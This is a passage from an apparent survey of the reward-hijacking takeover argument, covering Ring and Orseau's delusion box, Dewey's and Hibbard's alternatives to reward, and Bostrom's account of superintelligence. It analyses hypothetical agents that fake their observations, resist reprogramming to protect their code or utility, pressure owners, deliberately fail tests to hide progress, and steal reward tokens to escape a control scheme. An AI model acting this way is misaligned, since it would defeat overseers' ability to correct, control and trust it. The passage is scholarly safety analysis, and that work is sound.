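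The same paper gives an example of an agent that stops exploring. In Statement 5, Ring and Orseau consider an agent that values only the survival of its code, in a world that might delete the code for one step whenever the agent takes a certain action. Once the agent finds this probable enough, it never takes that action again, so it will never find out if the world later becomes harmless. The proof technique comes from Orseau's earlier work on AIXI. A reward-seeking agent that gave up exploring too soon might likewise stay below the threshold forever. *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* therefore makes a firmer claim than its source supports when it cites the delusion box paper for AIXI's decline into reward hijacking, because that paper assumes the agent knows about the box.

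### Goals, predictions and knowledge

Statement 2 is that the goal-seeking agent, which has a fixed goal instead of collecting rewards, will use the delusion box too. Its utility depends only on its observations, so it can satisfy the goal by using the box to produce the right observations.

Suppose a robot's goal is to see a finished table through its camera. Three steps of suitable images satisfy the goal, building a table takes 13 steps, and each step of delay halves the goal's value. Faking the images is then worth at least *P* times 1/2³, and building the table is worth at most 1/2¹³, so the robot fakes the images once *P* exceeds 1/2¹⁰, or about one in a thousand. The robot needs far less evidence than the reward-seeking agent because each step it saves doubles the value of the goal. If building the table took no longer than faking it, the robot would have no reason to use the box.

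The prediction-seeking agent has a different reason to use the delusion box (Statement 3). Each wrong prediction rules out possible worlds that hold at least half of the remaining weight, so the agent makes more mistakes learning a complicated world than a simple one. Suppose that all worlds with a delusion box together have a weight of 1/8, and that the true world alone has a weight of 1/2¹⁰⁰⁰. The agent then needs about three mistakes to conclude that a box exists, but it may need about a thousand to learn how the world behind the box works. It can avoid making those thousand mistakes by programming the box to produce endless zeros, which it can predict perfectly.

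The same calculation leads to the opposite result for the knowledge-seeking agent, which wants to rule out as many possible worlds as it can. If it writes its own observations, they are equally consistent with every world that has a box, so the weight of the remaining worlds never falls below 1/8. Observing the real world can bring that weight down toward 1/2¹⁰⁰⁰. Ring and Orseau conclude in Statement 4 that this agent will not use the box constantly. Their argument covers an ideal version of the agent that already knows which world it is in, and they only expect the learning version to behave similarly.

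Ring and Orseau suggested that a knowledge-seeking agent might be the best basis for an AGI. Hibbard objected that its utility function and horizon are very specialized, whereas people will want a solution that works for many kinds of agents. A robot that seeks knowledge has no reason to clean a floor once it has learned everything it can about the floor. Its utility also contains no term for what people want, so its honest observation of the world is little reassurance about how it would act. Hibbard proposed computing utility from the agent's learned model of the world instead of from its raw observations.

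The four agents also differ in what they can still see after using the box. The reward-seeking agent, the closest of the four to AIXI, has to replace only its reward and can leave the camera image unchanged. The goal-seeking and prediction-seeking agents have to replace their observations, which blinds them. Ring and Orseau make this point when they compare the agents with drug users, but it matters more for takeover, because a blinded agent cannot notice somebody walking toward its power cable, while the reward-seeking agent still can.

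### When the environment can rewrite the agent

In the first half of the paper, nothing can happen to the agents, so they have nothing to lose by using the box. Ring and Orseau had begun to remove this protection in a companion paper at the same conference, *Self-modification and mortality in artificial agents* (Orseau and Ring, 2011). There they let an agent change its own code, which the environment could read but not change. They tested their agents with the Simpleton Gambit. As LessWrong's *Simpleton Gambit* explains it, the agent can get a larger reward than it could in any other way, but only if it modifies itself so that it can never again do anything except a default action. An agent that maximizes utility accepts, and if it was wrong about the offer, it is left with a poor payoff and no way to improve it.

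The delusion box paper lets the environment write the code as well as read it. An action now has a third part, the agent's proposal for its own next version. The environment sends back the code *c* that will actually run, which may be something else. The agent computes the value of an action as

$$v_t(h,a)=\sum_{o}\rho(o\mid ha)\,\big[\,w(t,|h'|)\,u(h')+v_t(h',c(h'))\,\big]$$

where *h′* is the history after the action and the observation, and the observation includes the new code. In the earlier equation, the agent assumed that it would choose the best action at every later step. Here the next action is *c*(*h′*), whatever the new code would choose. The agent can therefore foresee that a bad replacement will act badly, and it judges the results by the utility function it has now.

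Everitt et al. (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, later concluded that the ability to self-modify is harmless if and only if the agent anticipates the effects of a modification and evaluates the future with its current utility function. This condition keeps the agent from drifting away from that utility function. It doesn't stop a reward-seeking agent from using the delusion box, because that agent already values whatever reward signal it receives.

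Ring and Orseau then define a survival agent, which has the same horizon as the reward-seeking agent. At each step, it gets a utility of 1 if its code is the original code and 0 otherwise. Statement 6 is that the best possible reward-seeking agent and the best possible survival agent behave identically in a special case.

The special case has two conditions. First, the agent's code can only be the original or a "simpleton" that always takes the same action, sets the box to show a reward of 0, and never changes back. Second, the agent can still see the true state of the world, including the true reward, when it uses the box. While the original code is running, it sets the box to 1 and receives a reward of 1. After the environment has replaced the code with the simpleton, the reward is 0. The reward is therefore 1 exactly when the code has survived, which is also the survival agent's utility,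 so the two agents make the same choices if they have the same horizon and knowledge.

If 1,000 steps remain, a plan that keeps the robot's code intact for 400 of them is worth 400 to either agent, and a plan that keeps it intact for all of them is worth 1,000. How clean the floor is no longer affects the total, so cleaning has value only if it helps the code survive, for example because the owner would reprogram a robot that stopped cleaning.

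The result depends heavily on what the simpleton does with the box. If the simpleton left it set to 1, the reward would be 1 with either code, so the reward-seeking agent would have no reason to protect its code, while the survival agent would still resist any change. This is the bargain in the Simpleton Gambit, and a reward-seeking agent would accept it. The version with a reward of 0 is more realistic, because people who reprogram a robot that has been faking its score are likely to remove the fake score too. But the agent protects its code only to protect its reward, so it would have much less reason to resist people who could credibly promise to leave the reward at its maximum.

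Ring and Orseau believed that the argument applied more generally. They wrote that optimal reward-seeking agents in the real world can behave precisely like survival agents under "reasonable circumstances", and that it was reasonable to assume a learning agent would do the same in the limit. The argument for Statement 6 covers neither extension, because it concerns an agent that knows its environment completely and has only two possible programs.

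The other agents face harder choices. The prediction-seeking agent can benefit from the box only by cutting itself off from real observations, so it has to give up correct predictions whenever it checks for danger. The goal-seeking agent may have to find a safe place before using the box to show itself the observations it wants, or it may pursue its goal without the box if that is less dangerous. The knowledge-seeking agent also has to survive, but according to Statement 7 it is not equivalent to the survival agent, because it needs more than survival to gain knowledge.

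### Where people would come in

Ring and Orseau's model contains no people. The danger to the agent is that "the environment" changes its code, and the paper does not specify whether an engineer, a virus or a cosmic ray causes the change. The paper also assumes that the inner environment cannot access the program in the box, so the reward signal is safe as long as the agent's code is intact. A real owner could try to take back the button or switch off the agent, but the model represents only the second possibility, as a change to the agent's code.

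If the scenario includes people who sometimes reprogram the agent, Statement 6 implies that the agent has a reason to stop them. This is step 4, except that the paper does not discuss gathering resources. How the agent would stop them depends on the world. Ring and Orseau come closest to discussing violence when they remark that the goal-seeking agent might make itself safe "by hiding, by eliminating threats, or by negotiating with the environment". They do not argue that it would choose to eliminate threats.

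A survival agent may have reason to protect people. Suppose its owner has a 0.1% chance per step of reprogramming it, but the owner's repairs cut the chance of a fatal breakdown from 1% per step to 0.1%. The agent can expect to last about 500 steps with the owner and only 100 without. Once it learns to repair itself equally well, it could expect to last about 1,000 steps without the owner, and the owner becomes a liability. So the equivalence with a survival agent leads to takeover only if the agent no longer needs people and can get rid of them.

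Statement 6 does not cover that ability, which is step 5. The optimal agent knows its world completely and has unlimited computing power, but the world still determines which of its actions work. If the world replaces the agent's code at the tenth time step whatever the agent does, even the optimal survival agent lasts only until then.

The paper thus supports the first three steps, though it takes the first as a definition and the second as an assumption, and it supports a narrow form of the fourth. Some of this support is informal. Ring and Orseau chose to offer "statements" and "arguments" instead of theorems and proofs, but gave proofs where they could. Hibbard observed that the arguments about the box "are not complete proofs though they are written formally". This hardly matters for Statement 1, because its inequality is easy to check by hand if one grants its assumptions. It matters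 more for the step from the special case in Statement 6 to real agents, which has no calculation to check.

### Can AIXI represent its own destruction?

A serious objection to applying any of this to AIXI is that AIXI stands outside the world it reasons about. Its equation maximizes over every action up to the end of its life, and each candidate program takes those actions as input. None of these programs describes a computer in the world that produces the actions. AIXI might learn that falling anvils damage cameras and interrupt rewards, but if an anvil were about to fall on the machine running it, AIXI would still plan as if it would go on choosing actions afterwards.

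Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, call AIXI a "Cartesian dualist", after Descartes' separation of mind and matter. They compare it to a person playing a video game, who watches the screen and presses buttons without believing that the game is simulating them. *Embedded Agency* (2019) similarly notes that AIXI is not computable, so it has more computing power than any environment it can reason about. AIXI therefore does not consider worlds that contain a second AIXI, as *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* explains.

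The objection does little to weaken the first three steps, because the button, the cable and the owner's hand are all outside the agent, and AIXI can model them. It can also predict that people will try to take the button back, so it has a reason to defend the button. But it may have no reason to defend its own computer. Experience could provide a partial substitute, for instance if damage to nearby hardware had reduced its reward before. Martin, Everitt and Hutter's interpretation of AIXI's missing probability as a chance of death offers another. In neither case would AIXI understand that its choices come from the computer, so it might defend the computer's plug less well than the button, leaving people an easier way to stop it.

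Ring and Orseau answer part of this in the second half of the delusion box paper. The agent's code is an object in the inner environment, and the equation takes the agent's future actions from whatever code the environment returns. Such an agent can represent its own replacement and plan to avoid it, which AIXI cannot do. But Ring and Orseau achieved this by changing the agent, so Statement 6 does not apply to AIXI as Hutter defined it. They also kept the device that runs the code outside the environment. The device is infinitely fast, and nothing in the environment can break it, slow it down or cut its power.

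Orseau and Ring went further in *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* (2012), defining a measure of intelligence for agents whose environment computes them, can modify them, and limits them in time and space. Another paper that year, *Memory Issues of Intelligent Agents*, considered an agent whose memory is part of its environment, so the environment can change what the agent remembers. In some such environments, only an agent that acts partly at random can be optimal.

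Wyeth and Hutter doubt the usefulness of the most radical of these models, in which the agent is only bits on the tape of the machine that computes the world. They accept that it seems to capture every problem of being inside an environment, but say it assumes too little to be a convincing theory of intelligence. They prefer reflective AIXI, a variant developed at Yudkowsky's institute, by then called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. It adds a special kind of oracle to the programs that the agent considers, so that the agent's hypotheses include worlds containing agents like itself. Reflective AIXI still has unlimited computation, and Wyeth and Hutter say it is unclear how it treats recursive self-improvement.

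Wyeth and Hutter also examined the most direct repair, letting AIXI predict its own actions by the same rules as everything else. Researchers had generally assumed that this would fail, but had not proved it. Wyeth and Hutter found that it can fail even in a very simple world that returns each action to the agent as its next input. For some sequences of actions, the agent never reliably learns to expect the copy. However, an adversary would have to choose such a sequence, and the agent might never produce one itself. Rescaling the probabilities so that they add up to 1 removes the failure in worlds without randomness, but whether it does so in random worlds is not yet known.

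## Dewey's and Hibbard's alternatives to reward, 2011 to 2012

At the August 2011 conference where Ring and Orseau presented their work on what reward maximizers would do with a delusion box, Daniel Dewey argued in *Learning What to Value* that people should not build very capable agents to maximize reward, and described two designs that maximize something else. Bill Hibbard added a third design in *Model-based Utility Functions* in 2012. None of the three designs satisfies step 1 of the takeover argument, which is that the agent maximizes the total of its reward signal.

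### Dewey's case against rewards

Dewey began with the mathematician I. J. Good's prediction of an intelligence explosion, in which an AI repeatedly improves its own design. The outcome for people then depends on whether the AI still acts as they intended. Rewards look like a convenient way to ensure this, since the owner only has to reward the right behavior.

Dewey objected that in the real world, reinforcement learning can define only agents whose goal is to maximize expected reward, and that this is not a human goal. If the owner of a cleaning robot rewards it for clean floors, cleaning becomes a means of getting rewards, and the robot stops cleaning when it finds a better one. Rewarding something else, such as honesty, doesn't solve this, because honesty then becomes a means of getting rewards too.

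"Ultraintelligent Reward Maximizers Behave Badly", an appendix to the draft that circulated in spring 2011, claimed that all such agents take control of whatever gives out their rewards. Dewey explained online that a reward maximizer tries to bring about futures in which it receives as much reward as possible, so it predicts what its rewarder will do and may manipulate the rewarder. This covers steps 1 to 3 and the beginning of step 4, while calling the agents "ultraintelligent" assumes step 5.

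After the conference, Dewey reported that most people he talked to had understood the basic argument, but that almost none thought the problem was urgent or solvable.

### A utility over the agent's history

Dewey's first design changes one term in AIXI's rule. Let *h* be a complete history of actions and observations up to the agent's last step *m*, and let *P* be the probability of that history given the past and the next action *a*. If one leaves out the alternating sums and maximums by which the agent plans its later actions, AIXI's rule is

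$$a_k=\arg\max_{a}\sum_{h}P(h\mid \text{past},a)\,[\,r_k+\cdots+r_m\,]$$

and Dewey's is

$$a_k=\arg\max_{a}\sum_{h}P(h\mid \text{past},a)\,U(h)$$

Dewey called an agent that follows the second rule an observation-utility maximizer, or O-maximizer. Its designer writes the utility function *U*, which scores every possible history, and builds it into the agent. A chess-playing O-maximizer might score a history by the number of games it has won, so pressing a reward button would not change the score.

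The forum post *Universal agents and utility functions* pictures AIXI as an agent that uses any available means to push up bars on a screen, which represent its rewards. Replacing the rewards with a utility function lets a designer base the agent's choices on patterns in the world, but the post calls defining that function the "really hard" part.

Dewey wrote that he could not show how O-maximizers in general behave, because any agent can be described as one. For any agent *A*, if *U* is 1 when every action in the history is the one *A* would have taken, and 0 otherwise, then the O-maximizer with utility *U* does exactly what *A* does. AIXI is also an O-maximizer, with the sum of its rewards as *U*. So Dewey's first rule makes an agent no safer unless its designer also chooses a suitable *U*.

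A utility function that scores only what the agent sees is a poor choice. Ring and Orseau's goal-seeking agent had such a function and used the delusion box to fake its observations. Someone in the forum thread *a utility maximizing varient of aixi* objected that such a function doesn't account for what happens outside the agent's view. Because the history also contains the agent's actions, *U* could give a low score to any history in which the agent covers its own camera. But the designer would have to anticipate every such trick, and the agent would exploit any that the designer missed.

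Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, worked on giving AIXI a wider class of utility functions. They had to deal with hypotheses that predict only the beginning of a history and then stop, as if the agent had died. This problem is less obvious with rewards, because one can add up what the agent received before that point. But if *U* depends on whether the floor is clean on day 100, and the history stops on day 40, the designer has to decide what a history without a day 100 is worth.

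### Agents that learn what to value

Dewey's second design is for cases in which nobody can write down the right utility function in advance. He called it a value learner. It considers many candidate utility functions and treats its experience as evidence about which one is right:

$$a_k=\arg\max_{a}\sum_{h}P_1(h\mid \text{past},a)\sum_{U}P_2(U\mid h)\,U(h)$$

*P*₁ is the probability of a future, as before. *P*₂ is the probability that *U* is the right utility function, given everything that happens in that future. The agent scores each future with every candidate utility function and averages the scores, using *P*₂ as the weights.

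*Value learners & wireheading*, a later essay on Dewey's design, uses the example of a sandwich delivery drone to explain why *P*₂ has to depend on the future. The drone does not know whether its customer is at home or at work, but it can find out. Suppose that delivering to the right place is worth 1 and finding out subtracts 0.1. If the drone scored its plans with its present 50/50 weights, either destination would be worth 0.5 whatever it learned, so finding out would lower the total to 0.4. If it uses the weights it will have after finding out, then finding out and delivering to the right place is worth 0.9, so a value learner has a reason to ask what people want.

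The essay also points out that the design is simpler than it looks. The inner sum depends only on the history, so one can write it as a single function

$$V(h)=\sum_{U}P_2(U\mid h)\,U(h)$$

and the value learner is then an O-maximizer with *V* as its utility. The designer no longer has to know the right utility function, but does have to supply *P*₂, a rule for what counts as evidence about it.

A badly chosen *P*₂ recreates the reward-button problem. Suppose a robot considers two utility functions. One measures how well it cleans the house, at which it can score 0.6, and the other measures how well it stands still, at which it can score 1. If asked, its owner has a 90% chance of choosing cleaning. If *P*₂ puts all its weight on whatever the owner says, asking and then obeying is worth 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.64. Pressuring the owner into saying "stand still" is worth 1, so the robot does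 that. If *P*₂ ignores answers given under pressure, the weights stay at 0.9 and 0.1, and standing still after a forced answer is worth only 0.1, so the robot does best to ask without applying pressure.

Under the second rule, but not the first, the average of the weights the robot expects to have afterwards equals its present weights, whatever it plans to do. An agent with such a rule can expect to learn something, but it cannot plan to learn a particular answer. According to *Value learners & wireheading*, this helps with safety only if people understand and trust the utility that results from the whole calculation.

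The essay proposes a test for designs that learn from people. In its example, an AI flags every 9 in a set of handwritten digits, and people correct its mistakes. If pressing a magic button that could rewrite human brains would raise the AI's expected utility, the design has a problem, even though the AI only sorts pictures. One repair is for the AI to predict people's corrections with a model that leaves out its own influence on them. The essay compares this to doublethink, because the AI would judge its plans by a model that it has reason to believe is false.

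In *Motivated Value Selection*, Armstrong (2015) studied how an agent's current values could lead it to manipulate the process by which it learns new ones. He found that the problem can be fully solved for agents that, like Dewey's, use probability distributions over utility functions. But he added that this approach may be too restrictive, because nobody yet knew of general agents with the required features.

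### Hibbard's model-based utility

Hibbard's design computes utility in two steps. The agent first learns a model of its environment from its history, and then computes utility from the state of that model. In slightly simplified notation, if *h* is the agent's history so far and *h′* is a future it is considering,

$$\lambda(h)=\arg\max_q P(h\mid q)\,2^{-\ell(q)},\qquad u(h')=\sum_z P(z\mid h',\lambda(h))\,u(z)$$

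The first formula picks the program *q* that best combines a good fit to the history with a short length. Hibbard's agent uses only this program, whereas AIXI keeps every program that fits. In the second formula, *z* is a sequence of the chosen model's internal states, such as where the dirt is at each step. The agent cannot observe these states directly, so it averages over the sequences consistent with *h′*.

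Hibbard's utility function still depends only on the history, so his agent is also an O-maximizer. But the agent uses its observations as evidence about the world, and seeing a clean floor has no value in itself.

He gave two examples of agents that choose not to delude themselves. To illustrate the calculation, suppose the cleaning robot has ten steps left and can cover its camera with a screen that always shows a clean floor. If it sweeps without the screen, the floor is clean 90% of the time. If it sweeps with the screen, the floor is clean 70% of the time, because the robot can't see the dirt. If it puts up the screen and stops sweeping, the floor stays dirty.

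| Plan | Expected steps with a clean image | Expected steps with a clean floor |
|---|---|---|
| Sweep without the screen | 9 | 9 |
| Sweep with the screen | 10 | 7 |
| Put up the screen and stop sweeping | 10 | 0 |

A robot that values clean images uses the screen, while one with Hibbard's utility function chooses by the last column and leaves the screen alone. Using the screen would hinder the second robot, because it needs its camera to find the dirt.

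The result depends on the robot having learned that the screen changes only the image. Suppose somebody once covered the camera for an hour, and the dirt was in the same places afterwards. A program in which the cover removes the dirt and then puts it all back needs more instructions than one in which the dirt stays put, so it is longer and has less weight. Suppose the robot averaged over both programs instead of choosing one. Sweeping with the screen in place would be worth 10 if the mistaken program were right and 7 otherwise, so the robot would still leave the screen alone unless it gave the mistaken program a probability above two thirds.

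Hibbard (2013), in *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, acknowledged that his design requires an accurate model. He did not consider this an objection, because an agent with an inaccurate model will fail in much simpler ways than wireheading, just as somebody who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer may shoot himself while trying to dry his hair. This is fair for gross errors, but a model can be accurate enough for everyday work and still be wrong about a screen that the robot has never tried.

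### Is every value-maximizer a reward maximizer?

Tim Tyler recommended Dewey's draft to a newsgroup in April 2011, in a thread also called *Learning What to Value*. Curt Welch agreed with the appendix about reward maximizers but thought its argument applied equally to Dewey's own designs. He argued that an O-maximizer, once built, must contain hardware that calculates the expected value. It can then be described as two machines, one that calculates a value and another that picks actions to maximize the first one's output. The agent can physically modify the value hardware, whether people call it part of the agent or part of the environment, and Welch concluded that a sufficiently intelligent agent will always realize that it could tamper with that hardware.

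Tyler partly agreed. He saw some advantage in putting the value calculation inside the agent, because the designer can then build in the goal directly, while a reward maximizer has to work it out from a signal. He thought such systems would probably wirehead unless their designers took special care, but he did not think all of them would.

Hibbard used algebra to show that a reward maximizer can make the same choices as any O-maximizer. Its reward is 0 at every step before the last and equals the O-maximizer's expected utility at the last step. If so, he asked, why wouldn't the bad behavior described in the appendix also apply to O-maximizers?

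Dewey replied that rewards, by definition, come from the environment, so one cannot call a formula's result a reward and conclude that the agent is a reward maximizer. The distinction matters for how an agent treats its value hardware. Hibbard's construction gives matching choices only as long as the reward equals the formula's result. If the reward is a physical signal that somebody can change, a reward maximizer has a reason to change it.

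The main reply to Welch is that an O-maximizer judges every plan by its current utility function, including a plan to change that function. Suppose the cleaning robot could rewrite its utility so that every idle step scored 1,000. If it chose plans by predicting the number its value hardware would show later, it would make the change and expect 10,000 over ten steps. But if it scores predicted futures with its current function, rewriting its utility scores 0 because it leads to a dirty floor, while sweeping scores 9. Both designs could have identical value hardware, but one planner predicts the hardware's future output and the other uses the hardware to evaluate a predicted future.

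Hibbard came to accept this reply. *Model-based Utility Functions* argues that, under some usual assumptions, agents able to modify their utility functions will not choose to. In his 2013 note, he used himself as an example. He predicts from his model of the world that taking methamphetamine would make him stop valuing his health and his wife, and he objects to that because he values them now.

Welch was right that the hardware is physical and that an agent can notice it. His argument fails because he assumes that the planner must maximize the hardware's future output. The equations for O-maximizers rule out such a planner, but an engineer trying to build an O-maximizer could still build that kind of planner by mistake.

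Eurisko, a program Douglas Lenat built around 1980, shows that self-modification can go wrong in practice. It was designed to make discoveries in many fields while revising its own heuristics and goals. In *Utility function security in artificially intelligent agents*, Yampolskiy retells Lenat's account of leaving it to run overnight and often finding it "dead" in the morning. It had changed its rules so that making no errors counted as much as making new discoveries, and then met the new standard by doing nothing. Another of its rules searched for highly rated rules and added itself to the list of their proposers, which earned it a very high rating. Lenat solved the problem by separating the reward function's code from the code Eurisko could change.

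Eurisko is evidence for Welch's concern about real machines, but it does not refute Dewey's reply, because a program that had judged the change by its old rules would have seen that the change led to a night without discoveries. Lenat's repair may not work for more capable systems. Yampolskiy expected a superintelligence to break through any such barrier or get a third party to do it. Welch expected an arms race between increasingly intelligent agents and new protections. He suggested, as one protection, entangling the value calculation so thoroughly with the rest of the machine that an agent could not tamper with it without destroying itself.

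Judging changes by the present utility function has a drawback, because the robot judges its owner's changes the same way. Suppose the robot's utility counts only clean floors, and the owner wants to add a penalty for noise at night. The robot predicts that with the new utility function it would keep the floor clean for 7 steps instead of 9. The change would lower its total by 2 under the present function, so the robot has a reason to prevent it. This resembles step 4, with the utility function in place of the reward signal. A value learner need not resist, because it can treat the owner's request as evidence about the right utility function, but whether it does so depends on *P*₂.

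### What the utility refers to

In *The Wirehead Problem*, Tyler gave two conditions an agent must meet to avoid wireheading. It must judge changes to its goals by its current goals, and its goals must accurately represent the state that people want it to bring about. Dewey's reply to Welch deals with the first condition. Tyler thought the second caused most of the trouble.

His example is a superintelligence that is supposed to cool the planet. If its goal is to lower the readings of a set of thermometers, it can put them in liquid nitrogen. Another machine is supposed to find prime numbers, but its utility refers to a counter of the primes found so far, so it can increase the counter without testing any numbers. Both machines can do this without changing their utility functions, and even with a perfectly accurate model of the world, because their utilities refer to the wrong part of it.

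This problem arises directly in Hibbard's design, because the designer cannot point to the variable for dirt in a model that the agent has not yet learned. Hibbard therefore wrote the utility as a specification that the agent later matches to structures in its model. He accepted that this builds in assumptions about the environment and will not work in arbitrary environments, but he expected it to work for agents that people design for the physical world.

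Suppose the specification for the cleaning robot is "the thing that makes the camera image darker when the floor has not been swept". The robot's learned model may contain both the dirt on the floor and the amount of light reaching the lens, and the description fits either. If the robot matches it to the light, it can satisfy its utility function by putting up a bright screen. It would then be wireheading even though its model is correct and its utility function is unchanged. Adding more examples of clean and dirty floors helps only if some show a dirty floor with a lot of light reaching the lens, or a clean floor with little.

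A match can also fail after it has worked for years. Yampolskiy lists "ontological crises", which Peter de Blanc described in 2011. In an ontological crisis, an agent learns a new way of representing the world, and its old utility function no longer fits. If the robot's first model divides the floor into tiles that are either clean or dirty, its utility function can count the clean tiles. A better model might describe only particles, and the original utility function doesn't specify how many particles make a tile dirty. Yampolskiy also thought a clever agent might change its representation on purpose to disable part of its reward mechanism.

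Even if an agent could find in its model anything that people described, people would still have to decide what to ask for. Welch thought that a person's ethics were spread throughout the brain's wiring, so following one person's wishes exactly would mean copying that wiring into the machine and updating it as the person changed. He suggested that sensors in people's brains could transmit the brains' own reward signals to the robots. Each person would then be a reward button, and he saw that the robots could wirehead by blocking or faking the signals.

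Later work accepted the move away from rewards and treated the choice of values as the harder problem. *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* sets aside today's reward maximizers and considers future systems whose utility functions value states of affairs, citing Dewey and Hibbard. It says that such functions are difficult to specify. *MIRI Technical Research Agenda*, from Yudkowsky's institute, calls a solution to value learning "vital" and describes the existing work as attempts to start making progress. Yampolskiy, however, concluded that wireheading remained unsolved for self-improving machines above a certain level of ability, although many people believed that such machines would choose not to wirehead.

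## The argument in books by Bostrom, Hibbard and Russell

Three books published between 2014 and 2019 brought the argument to people who did not read papers on AIXI. The first was *Superintelligence*, by Nick Bostrom, a philosopher who directed the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford. Bostrom (2014) treats reward as one of many goals that people might give to a machine far more intelligent than themselves.

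### Why a satisfied agent keeps expanding

Bostrom uses the term "perverse instantiation" for an outcome that satisfies a goal as written but violates its designers' intent. An AI told to make people smile might paralyze their faces into permanent smiles. An AI told to maximize its discounted future reward might short-circuit its reward pathway and hold the signal at its maximum. In Bostrom's account, rewarding good behavior works until the AI gains a "decisive strategic advantage", a lead so large that nobody can stop the AI. After that, seizing the reward mechanism yields more reward than pleasing the trainer.

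In this passage, Bostrom assumes steps 1 and 2 and states step 3 in a sentence, without an inequality like Ring and Orseau's. He also makes step 3 depend on step 5, which he argues for in earlier chapters, concluding that the first superintelligence might well gain such a lead.

Bostrom's main contribution is to step 4. He argues that an AI would keep acting on the world even with its reward signal at maximum, just as a heroin addict acts to secure the next dose. Holding the signal there may take hardly any of the AI's time or intelligence. Since the AI values only reward, it would use the rest to make the signal stronger, make it last longer or protect it from disruption. Another backup system could always be useful, and if the AI ran out of ideas for reducing the risk, it could build more computers to look for new ones.

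Bostrom calls the result "infrastructure profusion", in which an agent turns large parts of the reachable universe into equipment for some goal, and people lose the future they could have had. People may threaten the reward signal, but even if they don't, they are made of atoms and depend on resources that the AI could use.

Bostrom also explains why the resources needed for expansion would not stop the agent, which Yudkowsky's 2005 light cone scenario does not. Once an AI can build a probe that copies itself, it needs to launch only one, and the copies can continue the expansion. Even an AI that cared only about its home planet could use materials from distant stars to fortify it. Expansion could therefore continue even if each new layer of defense added very little protection.

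This partly answers the objection that an agent with a steep discount gains almost nothing from defending its reward. With a discount factor of 0.9, cutting the risk from 0.1% to 0.01% per step adds only about 0.08 to the expected total. An agent would not give up even one step of full reward for that gain, but it would take the gain if its machines did the building while its reward continued.

But if the defenses took 100 steps to build, the same improvement would be worth only about two millionths of a step's reward at the start. Even a slight chance that building them would provoke people into cutting the power would outweigh that gain. Bostrom avoids this difficulty by assuming that the AI already has its decisive advantage. He accepts that expansion may not be worthwhile for an agent that lacks technology that makes expansion easy, or that has rivals of similar strength.

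The assumption also affects what people would see beforehand. Yudkowsky had described to Goertzel in 2003 how an AI could cooperate while it is weak and stop when it no longer needs to, and Bostrom called this pattern the "treacherous turn". He added that an AI might deliberately fail difficult tests to hide its progress. Developers might also have years of evidence that more intelligent systems are safer, because better driverless cars crash less often, and rely on it when they build a machine for which this is no longer true.

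In one of his variations, an AI accepts being shut down because it expects its successor to pursue the same goal. A reward maximizer would not normally do this, since the successor's reward would not be its own.

The later technical paper *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* cites Bostrom's book for the claim that an agent which had taken over the world and neutralized people could give itself maximal reward for the rest of its lifetime.

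### Rewards with an upper limit

An obvious remedy is to give the agent a goal that it can finish. Capping the reward per step does not achieve this, because the agent can still gain more by collecting the maximum for longer. Capping the total reward looks more promising. Bostrom examines limited goals using the example of a factory AI that makes paperclips, and his reasoning also applies to a cap on total reward.

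| Goal | Why the AI might not stop |
|---|---|
| Make at least a million paperclips | It may have miscounted, and extra paperclips reduce the chance of a shortfall |
| Make exactly a million | It can count and inspect them again, and build computers to check its reasoning |
| Make between 999,000 and 1,001,000 | It can never be completely certain that the number is within the range |
| Adopt any plan with a 95% chance of success | The first such plan it finds may be the one that maximizes the chance of success |

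In the first three cases, a sensible agent never becomes absolutely certain that it has succeeded, so more checking always has some value. The last case fails differently, because a rule that accepts any good enough plan does not exclude an extreme one.

How worrying this is depends on how much utility the agent loses by checking. Suppose a robot stops gaining utility after a total reward of 100, and thinks there is one chance in a million that it has received nothing. Further checking can then add at most 0.0001 to its expected utility, so a small penalty for using energy would make it stop. Bostrom allows for such remedies and mentions goals that penalize plans with very wide effects, but he claims that finding a real solution is much harder than convincing oneself that one has found it.

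He also describes a capped reward that people might use to control an AI. The AI would value "cryptographic reward tokens", which are numbers that act as keys to ciphers built into its motivation system before it starts running. It could not produce them by wireheading, or tampering with its own reward signal. People would keep the tokens somewhere safe, hand them out while the AI cooperated, and destroy them if it tried to take them. The first token would provide 99% of the utility the AI could ever get, the second 99% of the remainder, and so on.

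Bostrom says that the AI would always cooperate if rebelling carried at least a 2% risk of losing the next token and cooperating carried less than 1%. The figures support this by a narrow margin. If the utility still available is 1 and a failed rebellion ends the supply of tokens, cooperating is worth more than 0.99 × 0.99 = 0.9801, even if the AI counts only the next token. Rebelling is worth at most 0.98, even if success brings all the tokens at once.

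The scheme's weak point is the people who hold the keys, who might change their minds, raise their standards, fail to notice good work or become unable to hand over the tokens. If they withheld each token with a probability of 3% and a missed token were lost for good, cooperating would have an expected value of 0.97, and an AI with a 98% chance of stealing the keys would do better to rebel. Bostrom thinks an unconfined AI might find the theft very easy. The scheme also requires people to judge whether the AI's work is good for them, which is the difficulty Dai raised in 2002.

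Bostrom suggests that a capped reward might also restrain an early superintelligence if it suspected it was living in a computer simulation run by a more advanced civilization. If it wanted only a few tokens, a simulation could satisfy it fully. It might therefore cooperate in case the simulators reward cooperation, even if it could take over. An AI that wanted as many paperclips as possible would mostly disregard the possibility that it was in a simulation, because it could make far more in a real universe. This restraint depends entirely on what the AI believes about hypothetical simulators, so it would not be a reliable safeguard.

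### Goertzel's objection

Ben Goertzel, Yudkowsky's opponent in the 2003 exchange about AIXI, reviewed Bostrom's book at length in an article also titled *Superintelligence* (Goertzel 2015). He quotes the example of the short-circuited reward signal and argues that such cases refute certain simplistic designs but do not establish anything general about machine intelligence. He suggests that an AI might absorb human values from its dealings with people without maximizing any explicit function, though he accepts that it could still learn the wrong lessons or turn on its makers.

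Goertzel also attacks the general principle behind Bostrom's version of step 4, that agents with very different goals would all find survival and resources useful. Bostrom writes that a "broad spectrum" of agents would pursue them. Goertzel asks whether that means 90% of likely agents or 0.01%, and says nobody knows enough to give a number. He compares the principle to a dog's prediction that superintelligent dogs will care mainly about sex, meat and running around in fields. The AIs that people build will also not be a random sample of possible minds, because people will design and teach them.

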